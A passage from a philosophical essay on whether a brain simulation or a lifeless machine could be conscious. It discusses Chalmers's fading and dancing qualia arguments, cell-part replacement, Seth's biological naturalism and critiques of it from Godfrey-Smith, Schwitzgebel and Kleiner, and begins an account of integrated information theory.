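But the odds depend on who writes the list. Another author could list sorting, searching, counting, translating and proving theorems, all of which survive simulation. A model of a brain would not have the brain's weight, temperature or use of ATP, but it would have its ability to remember a telephone number. Counting examples can't determine whether consciousness would carry over too. That would take an argument about experience itself. Nobody can compare a brain's experience with a machine's from outside, so philosophers have tried to construct such an argument by imagining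 a single subject whose material changes a little at a time.

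## Replacing a brain or a cell part by part

In 1980 Zenon Pylyshyn imagined someone replacing a person's brain cells one by one with chips that respond to every signal as the cells did. The person would probably go on talking just as before. Godfrey-Smith (2023), who doubts that minds can be made of just any material, admits that such stories have great intuitive force. Chalmers (1995) built two arguments on these stories in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache.

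### Fading qualia

Chalmers begins by supposing, contrary to his own view, that a silicon system called Robot has the same organization as a person's brain down to the level of neurons but feels nothing because silicon is the wrong material. He then imagines a series of systems between the person and Robot. In the first, a chip replaces a single neuron. Converters turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip calculates what the neuron would have done, and other converters release the right electrical and chemical signals. In the second, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and a wire between them replaces the chemical connection. The silicon region grows until no neurons remain and only its border with the body needs converters. Every system behaves exactly as the person would.

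Suppose the person is at a basketball game, sees bright red uniforms and has a throbbing headache. Robot, the last in the series, is assumed to experience nothing, so experience must disappear somewhere along the way. If it disappeared all at once, swapping one neuron for its chip and back could switch a whole field of vision off and on, and no known fundamental law has such abrupt breaks.

If experience faded gradually, some system in the middle, Joe, would see a tepid pink and feel only a twinge. But Joe has the person's organization, so he says that the uniforms are bright red and his head is throbbing, and he believes it. He is conscious and thinks clearly, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the supposition that Robot feels nothing. His argument needs four premises:

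1. Devices can replace neurons without changing the brain's organization.
2. Experience does not vanish at a single step.
3. What a system believes depends on its organization.
4. A conscious, rational being whose faculties work properly is not massively mistaken about its own experience.

Searle rejected the third. He imagined a patient who goes blind as the chips go in and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in the patient's head could be the horrified thought, because the remaining neurons behave as they would have anyway and the chips do what the neurons they replaced would have done.

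Some blind patients insist that they can see, which appears to contradict the fourth premise. But their reasoning is impaired, while Joe reasons as well as anyone.

The argument allows that experience could fade by degrees, and the objection is to what Joe would then have to be like. It therefore doesn't rely on the assumption that small changes never add up to a large one, which would also lead to the false conclusion that one grain of sand is a heap.

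### Dancing qualia

Robot might still be conscious but see blue where the person sees red. Joe would then see some intermediate colour, and he need not be wrong about how vivid it is or how many shades he can tell apart. Chalmers has a second argument for this case, which uses a series of systems with 10 percent of the brain replaced, 20 percent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot lead from red to blue, so two neighbours in this series must have noticeably different experiences. They differ in one tenth of the brain, which is still neurons in the first system and silicon in the second. Chalmers imagines installing the silicon version of that tenth in the first system's head as a backup circuit, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the chips in control.

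Flipping the switch would change how an apple looks to the subject, say from red to blue, and flipping it repeatedly would make the colours dance. But the brain's organization would be the same as if nobody had touched the switch, so the subject would not flinch, hesitate or think that anything had changed. The argument assumes that a rational person who is paying attention notices a large change in experience. Chalmers keeps the replaced part small because switching half a brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare.

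That problem may arise whatever the size of the part. In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) accept that it would be absurd for someone to experience dancing colours without noticing, but they deny that anyone in the story does. They treat the body with the original visual cortex and the body with the silicon cortex as two different physical systems. The first sees red and the second sees blue, but neither experiences the change. This might work if remembering a colour uses the same circuit as seeing it. After the switch, the apple would look blue and the subject would also remember it as blue.

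Chalmers adds that the molecules in a brain are always being replaced, so if material could affect how we experience colour, our experience might be changing now without our noticing. But this process replaces water with water and protein with protein, so someone who thinks that neurons matter can reply that the kind of material stays the same.

In 1995 Chalmers thought the dancing argument was the stronger of the two. He has since changed his mind, according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025). The dancing argument does seem easier to resist, because the person with the switch is wrong only about a comparison with the past, while Joe, in the fading argument, is wrong about what he feels now.

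Running the experiment would not show whether the colour Chalmers experiences changes, because a circuit with the right organization guarantees that he reports a steady red either way. He predicts that he would give this report and that the evidence would be hard to dispute, but it would confirm only that the engineers had copied the circuit correctly.

### The same procedure on a cell

Chips cannot replace the parts of a cell. Every neuron contains ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes ATP from its spent form, ADP. *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis* (Chintaluri and Vogels, 2023) describes how pumps then use this ATP to move ions across the neuron's membrane. If a chip replaced the enzyme and correctly calculated how much ATP the enzyme would have made, the pumps would soon stop, because the chip would not make any ATP for them to use. A working substitute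 has to take in real ADP and release real ATP.

The same holds for the bacterium JCVI-syn3A. An artificial enzyme must act on real sugar, an artificial ribosome must join real amino acids into proteins, and an artificial membrane must keep real molecules in.

Once engineers had replaced two neighbouring neurons in the brain, they could drop the chemistry between them. But if they replaced two successive enzymes in the bacterium and connected the replacements with a wire, the cell would no longer make the molecule that used to pass between the enzymes. That molecule might have become part of the membrane or the DNA. Once wires had replaced all such molecules, the engineers would have an electronic model of a cell, and the model could not grow.

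Even if every substitute does real chemistry, someone still has to make the substitutes. The bacterium's own ribosomes make its enzymes and the proteins in new ribosomes. If engineers supplied 1,000 copies of a durable artificial enzyme that the cell could not make, ten rounds of division would spread them over 1,024 descendants, on average fewer than one each. The line would die out unless the engineers kept supplying more.

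When the bacterium stops being alive depends on the definition. By Rosen's standard, one such enzyme is enough, because the cell then contains a catalyst it does not make. A definition that requires the capacity to evolve gives nearly the same result, because the bacterium's descendants soon run out of an essential part. Both definitions are too strict, since they exclude a bacterium that is still feeding, growing and repairing itself. The 1974 account of autopoiesis allowed some permanent parts that the system does not produce. If artificial enzymes and ribosomes count as permanent parts, the cell stays autopoietic until the engineers fit a ready-made membrane, because an autopoietic system must produce its own boundary.

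Under Boden's definition, the cell becomes less alive gradually, and no single replacement turns it from living to dead. After its enzymes are replaced, it still builds ribosomes and membrane. When the ribosomes are replaced too, it still adds proteins and lipids to the membrane. Once the membrane is a manufactured shell, the cell builds almost none of its own body and mainly uses energy, like Grey Walter's robots. By a textbook list of the features of life, the cell would lose growth and reproduction but still use energy, so the list doesn't settle whether it is alive.

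But if the artificial ribosomes can use raw materials to build more of themselves, as well as the artificial enzymes and membrane, the cell stays alive at every step under all these definitions except a list that requires particular ingredients such as protein.

The thought experiment doesn't require the chips in Robot's brain to make more chips, so Robot is not alive by Boden's definition. If the fading argument works, Robot is still conscious, which would refute the premise that only living things are conscious.

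The bacterium's gradual loss of life as its parts are replaced doesn't show that a brain would gradually lose consciousness too. The fading argument depends on Joe being wrong about his own experience. A bacterium has no beliefs about whether it is alive, so it can gradually stop living without being wrong about anything.

### From chips in a head to a program

Robot has a separate chip for each neuron and a body that watches basketball. In a modelled brain, a few processors may do the work of billions of neurons. Chalmers tries to connect the two cases by imagining that tiny people, rather than chips, replace the neurons. The people then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does everything. He argues that the system would still be conscious if its causal organization survived, even in marks on paper, though the person doing the work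 would not have the system's experiences.

*Can consciousness be simulated?* (2022), a blog post, describes how he applies the same reasoning to uploading, where the fear is that the uploaded person would talk about consciousness without having any. The argument still applies to an upload that might be made without gradually replacing the brain, because it compares a series of possible systems. If the last of them is conscious, an identical system built all at once should be too. The argument doesn't settle whether the upload would be the same person.

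The fading argument extends to software only if running the program preserves the brain's causal organization, which can be disputed. A chip in Robot acts directly on the chips next to it. When one worker looks up the record for one neuron, does a calculation and changes the record for another, it is less obvious that the first record affects the second in the way the first neuron affected the second neuron. If doubling up changed the organization, identical speech would no longer guarantee identical beliefs, and the comparison with Joe would no longer support the argument. So someone can consistently accept that Robot is conscious and deny that the program is.

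Speed is a smaller obstacle. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku ran far slower than a real cortex, so no part of it could replace part of a working mouse brain. Chalmers concedes that the dancing qualia argument does not directly cover systems that run at different speeds. He suggests comparing the slow system with a slowed-down version of the original, and thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone could change the colours a system experiences.

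### Does the argument beg the question?

If consciousness does depend on neurons, experience will change as chips replace them, and the subject may be unable to tell. Seth reports that the philosopher Ned Block therefore objected in 2019 that the replacement story assumes what it is meant to prove. Block later applied the point to Joe, the subject in Chalmers's version of the story. Joe's introspection gets everything wrong, so on a natural reading something is wrong with Joe. Chalmers says that Joe's faculties work as well as the original person's because the organization is the same. According to Mogensen, Block replied in 2023 that this assumes the disputed claim that organization alone determines whether introspection is working.

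This is a serious objection to the fourth premise. The evidence for that premise is that people are usually right about whether they have a headache, but all those people have both the organization and the neurons, so we can't tell from their accuracy which of these it depends on. Still, the objection only removes a reason to think that Robot is conscious. Anyone who uses it to defend fading has to accept that Joe could be thoughtful, attentive and badly wrong about his own pain. Chalmers claimed only that this makes fading harder to accept.

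Mogensen proposes a way to avoid this problem. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that it has to be brain activity, much as water has to be H₂O. As chips replace Joe's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes unclear whether the thing in his skull still counts as a brain. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience. He definitely doesn't have a faded one, because that would require a different pattern. So Joe never sees pink while believing that he sees red, and there is no exact step at which his experience vanishes.

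The half-replaced bacterium shows that life can be vague in this way. Vagueness is harder to accept for consciousness, because it is difficult to imagine there being no fact about whether anyone feels a headache. Mogensen admits that his assumptions about vagueness and whole-brain patterns are both controversial.

### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) disputes the first premise. She argues that evolution has so intertwined the brain's metabolism with its information processing that very few materials could do everything a neuron does. One of her examples, which Seth takes up, is nitric oxide, which diffuses through cell membranes, whereas most chemical messengers cross between neurons at a synapse. A silicon neuron would have to detect nitric oxide at an unfeasibly large number of places.

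Brain cells other than neurons also matter. Cao cites evidence that one type, the astrocyte, directly controls some behaviour in fruit flies, including startle responses. The fly model described earlier contains only neurons.

Cao compares silicon brains with green ones. The brain's colour has no function, but a green duplicate would still be impossible if no set of green materials could do all of a brain's work. Cao points out that this is compatible with the principle Chalmers defends, which is that if two systems share an organization, they share their experiences. If nothing made of silicon can share a brain's organization, the principle may be true without implying anything about silicon.

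Cao's examples are a bigger problem for a half-replaced brain than for a program. A chip surrounded by living neurons has to release real nitric oxide, just as an artificial enzyme has to release real ATP. A program that models the whole brain can represent the gas as numbers, and functionalists reply that the model should include them. Cao warns that this could take a prohibitive amount of computation, since simulating even one interaction between two proteins, lasting less than a millisecond, takes an enormous amount. But that is the computation needed to model individual atoms. The Illinois model averages over them and still gets the length of the bacterium's cell cycle nearly right.

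Chintaluri and Vogels suggest an even closer link between a neuron's signals and its metabolism. Neurons often fire without any input, which looks like a waste of energy. But a quiet neuron uses little ATP, so it produces little of the ADP needed to make more ATP. ATP production stalls, and electrons may escape from the stalled machinery and form reactive oxygen species, which damage the cell. A spike uses up ATP, which restores the supply of ADP and restarts production. On this hypothesis, some spikes protect the neuron as well as sending a signal.

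Seth cites the paper as showing that some spikes do this, but it develops the hypothesis in five computer models and reports no such measurement. Damaging molecules build up in other kinds of cell when energy demand is low, but Chintaluri and Vogels say that nobody has observed this in neurons. Their best experimental support comes from earlier work on neurons that put fruit flies to sleep. In those neurons, the molecules alter a potassium channel and the neurons fire more. Chintaluri and Vogels also propose a direct test on Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that fire spontaneously. If the hypothesis is right, silencing these cells with an electric current should raise their ATP and reactive oxygen and make them die sooner.

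Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't show that a program can't reproduce the effect. One of the five models is a network of 10,000 simple neurons, much like those in the fly model, with an extra variable for each neuron's metabolic state. When the modellers switch off the input, activity collapses, and then the extra variable makes the neurons fire again, even though the computer has no mitochondria.

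### What would decide the matter

Experiments can determine which details affect what a brain does. Seth describes measures of "causal closure". Firing patterns are causally closed if, once they are set, lower-level facts make no further difference to later firing. Suppose researchers predict a neuron's next spike from the recent firing of all its inputs, and then add its ATP level to the data. If the prediction improves, a model that contains only firing is missing something that matters to the brain's organization, and the modellers should include it. Engineers design computers to be causally closed, but there was no evolutionary pressure for brains to be.

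More recently, in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), Block proposes that even a model with everything of this kind added may lack something consciousness requires, namely the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations. An obvious reply is that those processes might themselves be computations. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, which discusses the paper, Block anticipates this reply and answers that if we keep looking at lower levels, we will eventually reach something that is not a computation. That is true, but it is also true of a pocket calculator, whose lowest level is the physics of silicon, and a calculator made of something else would still add.

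No experiment of the kind Seth describes could test Block's proposal, because the subject would give the same reports whether or not the proposal was true. The same problem arises with Piper's electrical fields. Anyone who thinks a silicon brain's missing chemistry matters to experience needs a prior reason for connecting experience with living material.

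## Whether only living things can be conscious

Seth tries to give such a reason in an article published online in April 2025. A critical blog post, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, calls the article probably the most developed case for biological naturalism. Other researchers wrote commentaries on it, and Seth replied in *The stuff matters* (2026), whose title restates his main claim.

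### What biological naturalists claim

Searle introduced the name "biological naturalism" for a different view. As Seth summarizes it, conscious states are higher-level properties of brain processes and cannot be reduced to them. This view includes no claim about life as such. In his 1980 paper, Searle's condition for a machine to be conscious was that it have the brain's causal powers, so a lifeless device that had them would be conscious.

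Seth uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living things are conscious, and this usage is now common. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Evidencing Biological Naturalism*, defines the view in nearly the same way and adds that it makes consciousness depend on its medium. This is only loosely true, because living things could perhaps be made of many different materials. Seth rejects "carbon chauvinism", the claim that only carbon-based life can be conscious. He thinks that what a material is doing matters more than which material it is.

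Biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, is a much stronger claim than that only living things can be. Seth doesn't endorse it, though he also doesn't say what separates conscious organisms from the rest. The biochemist Nick Lane comes closer, proposing that even bacteria have a physical basis for feeling in the voltage across their membranes, which reflects how the cell is doing in its surroundings. Someone who accepted both biopsychism and strong artificial life would have to say that a good enough model of a bacterium feels something.

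The simplest evidence for biological naturalism is that every known conscious thing is alive. Seth thinks this makes the view no more speculative than computational functionalism. But every known conscious thing also contains carbon, and Seth doesn't conclude that consciousness requires carbon. Conscious animals have many things in common, and it takes an argument to show that life is the one that matters.

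### Seth's argument from prediction

Seth's argument has three main premises:

1. What a person consciously perceives is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals.
2. The brain makes these guesses mainly in order to regulate the body and keep it alive.
3. Regulating the body is continuous with what each cell does to maintain itself.

From these he concludes that consciousness depends on living material.

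The first premise comes from predictive processing, a family of theories about perception. The brain has no direct access to the world, so it has to infer what caused the signals from the senses. On these theories, it constantly predicts the signals it is about to receive, compares them with those that arrive, and uses the errors to improve its predictions. Seth holds that the content of conscious perception is the content of these predictions. He describes perception as a "controlled hallucination" because the brain generates what we see and the signals from the senses constrain it.

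Body temperature illustrates the second premise. Suppose the brain predicts 37.0 degrees and the body's sensors report 36.4. If the brain weights both equally, its best guess is 36.7. But it can also keep its prediction and make the body shiver until the sensors report 37.0, so the prediction works as a target. Seth suspects that brains evolved to predict because prediction helps with this kind of control. He also thinks that differences between predictions explain why experiences differ in character. On his account, vision presents objects in space because its predictions are about what is there, whereas emotions feel good or bad because their predictions keep the body in a state it can survive.

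The third premise extends the argument from brains to cells. Each neuron has to keep its own chemistry going, and some of its spikes may help protect the cell. Seth therefore sees no level in the brain where staying alive ends and hardware begins. A computer does have a level where hardware begins, because its designers made sure that programmers could ignore the chips.

To connect the cell with the brain more closely, Seth uses the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An organism can survive in only a few of the states that its matter could be in, so it has to keep away from the states that are improbable for it. If p(s) is the probability of a sensory signal s, its surprise is −ln p(s). An organism cannot measure its long-run average surprise directly, but it can reduce a quantity called variational free energy, which is never lower than the surprise:

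F = −ln p(s) + D.

Here D measures how far the organism's guess is from the best guess it could make given the signal, and is zero when the two are the same.

On this theory, perception reduces D and action reduces surprise. Suppose an animal's body is too cold 10 percent of the time, and a sensor signals "cold" with probability 0.8 when the body is too cold and 0.1 when it isn't. The probability of the signal is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, so its surprise is −ln 0.17, or 1.77. If the signal comes and the animal keeps its estimate of the chance that it is too cold at 10 percent, F is 2.09. If it raises the estimate to 47 percent, which is the best estimate given the signal, D falls to zero and F falls to 1.77. To lower F further, the animal has to change the signal. Once it has warmed up and the sensor stops signalling "cold", the surprise is −ln 0.83, or 0.19.

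Seth thinks that a cell maintaining its membrane and a brain perceiving the world both minimize free energy, and that in some physical sense they are doing the same thing. He admits that researchers still debate what this equivalence means and that the free energy principle's larger claims are controversial.

A laptop can also do the calculation about the cold animal. F still falls from 2.09 to 1.77, but the laptop doesn't maintain anything by lowering it. Seth expects this objection and replies that prediction in an organism is a physical process that minimizes a continuous quantity, and that an algorithm is only a poor copy of that process. But he assumes that the physical process matters to experience, which the free energy principle was supposed to help show.

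The physics Seth cites doesn't show that consciousness requires life either. Landauer's principle gives the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, so prediction always takes energy, but the principle applies to laptops as much as to brains. Seth also cites work by Sengupta and colleagues, who found that minimizing variational free energy makes a system metabolically efficient, since accurate predictions help it avoid changes of state that use a lot of energy. That would be a good reason for evolution to favour accurate prediction, but it doesn't show that a system without a metabolism would feel nothing.

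### From "depends on" to "requires"

Seth distinguishes two possible conclusions. The more modest is that we can understand human consciousness only if we remember that we are living organisms. He considers this the easier one to defend, provided that predictive processing is a useful framework. A functionalist can accept it, because it concerns what explains our experience and leaves open what else could have it. The stronger conclusion is that consciousness itself depends on a living substrate, and only this one supports the premise that nothing lifeless is conscious.

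When he turns to single cells, he argues that the mechanisms of prediction in organisms are embedded in the self-maintenance of cells, and then says that this embedding is necessary for the higher-level properties. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a description of how brains produce these properties doesn't rule out other ways of producing them.

Even if a function depends closely on life in every known natural case, there may be a lifeless way to perform it. A heart's pumping depends on muscle cells that constantly repair themselves, make ATP and maintain the voltages across their membranes. If the cells stop doing this, the heart stops, and nobody could separate the part of a living heart that pumps from the part that stays alive. Yet a steel pump also moves blood.

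Seth can answer that consciousness isn't like pumping, because features of life explain features of experience. He compares this with the history of biology, in which life became less mysterious as biologists explained what living things do. He argues that if being alive explains enough about being conscious, a necessary connection between them becomes more plausible. It does, somewhat, but his best example is the link between emotion and bodily control. That link explains why the feelings an animal has are good or bad, but not why it has any feelings at all, or why a lifeless system that controlled its temperature in the same way would have none.

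Experiments on living brains face a similar limit. Lane suspects that anaesthetics work by disrupting processes in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that make most of its ATP, and that the electromagnetic fields of mitochondria help to produce conscious states. Researchers could test this, but even if he is right and human consciousness depends on mitochondria, that would not show that every conscious thing needs them, just as a petrol car's need for petrol does not show that every car needs it.

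The commentary *If machines cannot be conscious, how would we know?* calls for biological naturalism to make experimentally testable predictions, since otherwise disputes about artificial consciousness may never end. The demand is fair, but Lane's hypothesis shows how hard it is to meet, because its testable predictions are about organisms and don't test the disputed claim that nothing else can be conscious.

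In *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, Reichert also finds Seth's argument inconclusive, though he does not defend computational functionalism. Seth concedes that his case "is not watertight" and may be wrong altogether.

### Godfrey-Smith's objection and his alternative

Godfrey-Smith is also a biological naturalist, but he thinks prediction is the wrong foundation for the view. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025), he accepts that prediction may well explain perception in many animals. He objects to the broader claim that everything an organism does serves to minimize surprise.

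Godfrey-Smith's main example is the male funnel-web spider, which spends nearly all its life in a den, ambushing prey. No female will come to the den, so to mate he has to leave it and face whatever is outside. Staying in the den for one more day would always be less surprising. But a population that contained both cautious and bold males would soon consist of the descendants of the bold ones. Seth has answered a similar worry by saying that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a way of keeping anything the same, and that the spider could maintain his own body by staying in the den.

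Corals are another example. Many release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, in response to cues such as the season. The timing can determine whether a coral has offspring, but it makes no difference to what the coral senses later, so the coral never finds out whether it got the timing right. One could say that the population registers the outcome, through the genes that become more common, but then "prediction" is only a metaphor and puts no limits on what any individual does.

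These examples weaken the link between Seth's second and third premises. He needs a single activity, minimizing surprise, to cover everything from repairing a membrane to seeing a tree. If action often serves other ends, predictive processing is only a theory of perception, which gives no special reason to consider the chemistry of cells. The examples don't count against biological naturalism itself, since the spider and the coral are both alive.

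Godfrey-Smith's own argument, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, starts from how matter behaves inside a cell. At the scale of nanometres, water molecules hit every larger molecule trillions of times a second. These collisions exert stronger forces than the cell's own machinery can, so the cell works by biasing random motion in useful directions. The biophysicist Peter Hoffman, whom Godfrey-Smith follows here, argues that such machinery can run entirely by itself only at this scale.

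This matters to philosophy because people tend to picture the physical basis of the mind as a large machine. Leibniz imagined walking through a thinking machine, as one might through a mill, and finding only parts that push one another and nothing that could explain a perception. Godfrey-Smith points out that an enlarged cell would look nothing like a mill. A visitor would see a storm of molecules with partly orderly results, and would have no good intuitions about what it could produce. This is a good reply to Leibniz, but if our intuitions about the storm are unreliable, we can't use them to conclude that a mind needs one.

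Godfrey-Smith next connects metabolism with simple forms of cognition. Every known organism with a metabolism senses some events and responds in ways that help to keep it alive. Bacteria, for example, switch genes on and off through chemical interactions that biologists can describe with "and", "or" and "not". Godfrey-Smith argues that these operations serve to keep the bacterium going, and that the same operations without any metabolic purpose would be a different sort of thing. This is his answer to anyone who might conclude that computation is what bacteria and minds share, and that life has nothing to do with it. He calls such activities "proto-cognitive", which is suitably cautious, since a bacterium may do all this without feeling anything.

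Unlike bacteria, animals with nervous systems have large groups of neurons whose activity rises and falls together, in rhythms that can spread across much of the brain. Godfrey-Smith (2026) returns to these rhythms in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* when arguing against the late twentieth-century assumption that a mind's physical make-up can hardly matter. Seth reports that Godfrey-Smith had already argued, much as Cao does, that a brain with silicon parts would work differently inside and eventually behave differently too.

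The neuroscientist Giulio Ruffini, in *Computation & Consciousness*, objects that the slogan "consciousness is not computation" depends on an ambiguity in the mathematical meaning of "computation". Seth similarly allows that continuous processes count as computation in some broad senses. In those senses, brain rhythms might be computations that an ordinary digital computer only approximates. But the rhythms raise a more basic difficulty for anyone who wants to show that only living things are conscious, because lifeless circuits can oscillate too. If rhythms are what matter, being alive is only the way animals come to have them.

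### Schwitzgebel's two kinds of biological naturalism

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains that biological naturalists are often unclear about which property computers lack and why it matters. He distinguishes two claims they might be making. The first is that computers can never have some broad ability that consciousness requires, for example because they lack a metabolism. The second is that computers are made of the wrong material, whatever they can do, so a machine could behave just like a frog, with a frog's memory and perception, and still feel nothing. He reads Godfrey-Smith as making the first claim and Searle as making the second, and thinks Block explores both.

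A defender of the claim about ability has to show that some ability is necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers could never have it. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can show both. The abilities that leading theories propose, such as sharing information widely within a system or monitoring one's own states, seem like ones a computer could have. If frogs are conscious, the necessary ability must be one that frogs have and computers never could. Computers are still poor at moving around in a complicated world, but he sees them improving and knows of no argument that they must stop short of frogs.

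Schwitzgebel challenges the claim that consciousness depends on what a thing is made of, using an argument he developed with Jeremy Pober. Intelligent aliens have plausibly evolved in many parts of the universe, and in many materials. It would be a strange coincidence if only we and perhaps a few others were conscious, while the rest behaved just as intelligently but felt nothing. So consciousness probably doesn't require our exact chemistry. Schwitzgebel argues that a biological naturalist who grants this must then explain why silicon chips are too different from us to be conscious when aliens with a different chemistry are not.

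Conscious aliens made of different molecules from ours would be a problem for anyone who thinks that consciousness requires particular molecules, but much less of one for Seth. Aliens that evolved would presumably eat, grow and repair themselves, whatever they were made of, so they would be alive and would not be a counterexample to the premise that only living things are conscious. Seth draws the line between things that maintain and produce themselves and things that don't, but he still has to explain why that difference should matter to experience.

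Schwitzgebel's other objection is that the claim about stuff deprives consciousness of any important psychological role. If two creatures learn, plan and cooperate equally well and only one is conscious, consciousness seems unnecessary for any of this. He grants that such a pair is possible but thinks that it needs an argument. A partial answer is that some artificial pumps for heart patients push blood in a steady stream, without a beat, yet beating is still how an ordinary heart moves blood. Consciousness might likewise be how animals do some things that machines do in another way. This answer makes such a pair intelligible but provides no evidence that one could exist.

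### Whether the properties are unique to life

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, the mathematician Johannes Kleiner welcomes Seth's article as a counterweight to computational functionalism but notes that machines could soon have most of the properties it discusses. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to design AI systems. Some experimental chips work continuously and depend on fine timing, as neurons do. Robots have bodies that interact with their surroundings. If consciousness depends on any of these properties, a suitably designed machine will have it.

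Kleiner concludes that biological naturalists face a dilemma. They can either name a definite property of life, which may soon force them to call some machines alive, or keep retreating to whichever properties engineers haven't yet copied.

Seth can accept the first option, since he says that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense. This would be a problem for him only if machines could easily have the property, as they can with minimizing prediction error. Metabolism in Boden's strict sense is harder to achieve. None of the systems Kleiner lists takes in raw materials and builds its own body from them, and a machine that did could reasonably be called alive. So the premise can survive Kleiner's objection if biological naturalists rely on metabolism and stop accepting prediction, timing or a body as a substitute. They would then also lose much of Seth's evidence,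 which is about prediction.

Kleiner proposes a definition of biological naturalism that doesn't mention life. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested that being able to feel pain is having a certain kind of organization, which can be described as an abstract machine. Kleiner generalizes this to any mathematical description, and defines biological naturalism as the view that no such description fits everything that can feel pain. He argues that if this view is true, engineers could not make something conscious simply by giving it the right make-up, because they need a description of what they are building.

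This avoids the dilemma but has serious drawbacks. Suppose that consciousness required a metabolism that builds a body, and that somebody described such a metabolism exactly in mathematical terms. Only living things would then be conscious, yet biological naturalism could be false by Kleiner's definition. His definition also makes the view a claim about the limits of description, but nothing in Seth's or Godfrey-Smith's work on cells suggests that metabolism is beyond description, and the Illinois team has described a good deal of it.

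Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, rejects firm limits on which materials could support consciousness. It points to unexpected abilities in very simple systems and to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials. Seth uses similar work for the opposite purpose. He cites the biologist Michael Levin's xenobots as a sign of how much living material can do. Xenobots are clumps of frog cells that organize themselves and move in ways that such cells never do in a frog.

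These examples don't give either side much support, because they concern what systems can do, and Seth himself says they have no direct connection with consciousness yet. But hybrids are a problem for the claim that only living things can be conscious. A body made partly of living cells and partly of electronics might be neither clearly alive nor clearly lifeless. If consciousness requires life, it would then be unclear whether the hybrid could feel anything, and such vagueness is hard to accept about experience.

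### A modelled metabolism inside a modelled brain

Today's brain models leave out metabolism, but future ones could include it by putting a whole-cell model inside every modelled neuron. Each neuron would take up modelled sugar, make modelled ATP and use it to run modelled pumps. If the ATP ran out, the neuron would stop firing and die. Whether this would satisfy a biological naturalist depends on which features of life she thinks consciousness requires.

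Seth thinks that implementing the brain's relevant mechanisms in enough detail, and not just simulating them, would produce consciousness by definition. But computation isn't sufficient for metabolism, so by his rule about simulations the program has no metabolism. Seth favours the view that consciousness requires living material because of its metabolism and self-production. If that view is right, simulating the brain in more detail makes no difference. He allows that properties like metabolism might turn out to consist in a finer pattern of organization, but he means a pattern among other material components and processes, and the program still wouldn't take in material or build anything from it.

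Seth also describes a weaker version, in which consciousness depends on features such as continuous fields or exact timing, and only living things can have the right ones. Modelling a metabolism makes no difference here either, because the program would represent the fields as numbers and would need different hardware to have them.

In a third version, which Seth credits to Chalmers as "computational biological naturalism", consciousness is a computation that only living things can perform. The program might reproduce that computation's overall behaviour by performing a different one, and Seth thinks it is an open question whether this would be enough for consciousness. If so, a lifeless computer can be conscious and the premise is false. Otherwise, the modelled brain isn't conscious, however much chemistry it represents.

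Some biological naturalists argue that consciousness requires having something at stake. Living things have "skin in the game", as Seth puts it, because they fall apart unless they keep working to prevent it. In the program, modelled neurons die when their ATP runs out, but nothing in the computer falls apart. A programmer could give the modelled brain something real to lose by making the program delete itself when too many neurons died, but the same could be done with a spreadsheet. A robot that had to find electricity and avoid damage would be a better case. Seth accepts that such a robot could really regulate itself, but not that it would produce itself. If having something at stake were enough, the robot could be conscious without being alive, at least by Boden's definition.

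Someone could insist that metabolism is a pattern and that the program therefore has a metabolism. The modelled brain would then meet the requirement that conscious things be alive. The argument from dependence would still fail, because its other premise, that a modelled brain is not alive, would be false.

The argument works only if "alive" means the same thing in both premises. The modelled brain doesn't build or repair a body out of matter, so it is not alive. But Seth's evidence mostly connects experience with regulating a body, which a robot with factory-made parts could do. To complete the argument, a biological naturalist would have to show that experience depends on whether a thing makes its own body, and not only on whether it regulates one.

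## Whether a computer running a brain model has the brain's causal structure

A modelled brain might lack consciousness for a reason unrelated to life. Consciousness may depend on how the parts of a physical system affect one another, and the parts of a computer may affect one another in the wrong way, whatever program it runs. To assess this, we have to look at what the computer does as it runs the program.

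In the fly model described earlier, suppose neuron A contacts neuron B through 40 excitatory synapses. When the real A fires, it releases a chemical messenger onto B, while thousands of other neurons act on their own neighbours. In a computer with one processor, A's voltage is a number in memory that affects nothing until the processor fetches it. The processor compares the number with the firing threshold, −45, and registers that A has fired. It then looks up A's contacts, fetches the number for B's input, adds 11 and stores the result, before using the same circuits for the next neuron. Larger computers do many of these steps in parallel, but the numbers for A and B still affect each other only through a processor.

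Nobody disputes this description. People disagree about whether a machine that works this way has the brain's causal structure.

### Integrated information theory and a 117-unit computer

According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness belongs to a physical system's cause-effect structure. This is roughly how the present states of the system's parts constrain what they were doing a moment ago and what they will do next. The structure must also be integrated, meaning that any way of cutting the system in two would change the structure.

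Two switches that copy each other at every step are integrated, because cutting either wire would leave one switch independent of the other. If the first switch controls the second but the second has no connection back, the pair is not integrated, because cutting the connections from the second to the first would change nothing. For the same reason, a network in which signals only run forward has no integrated information. Under the theory's exclusion rule, when several overlapping systems have integrated information, only the one with the most is conscious.

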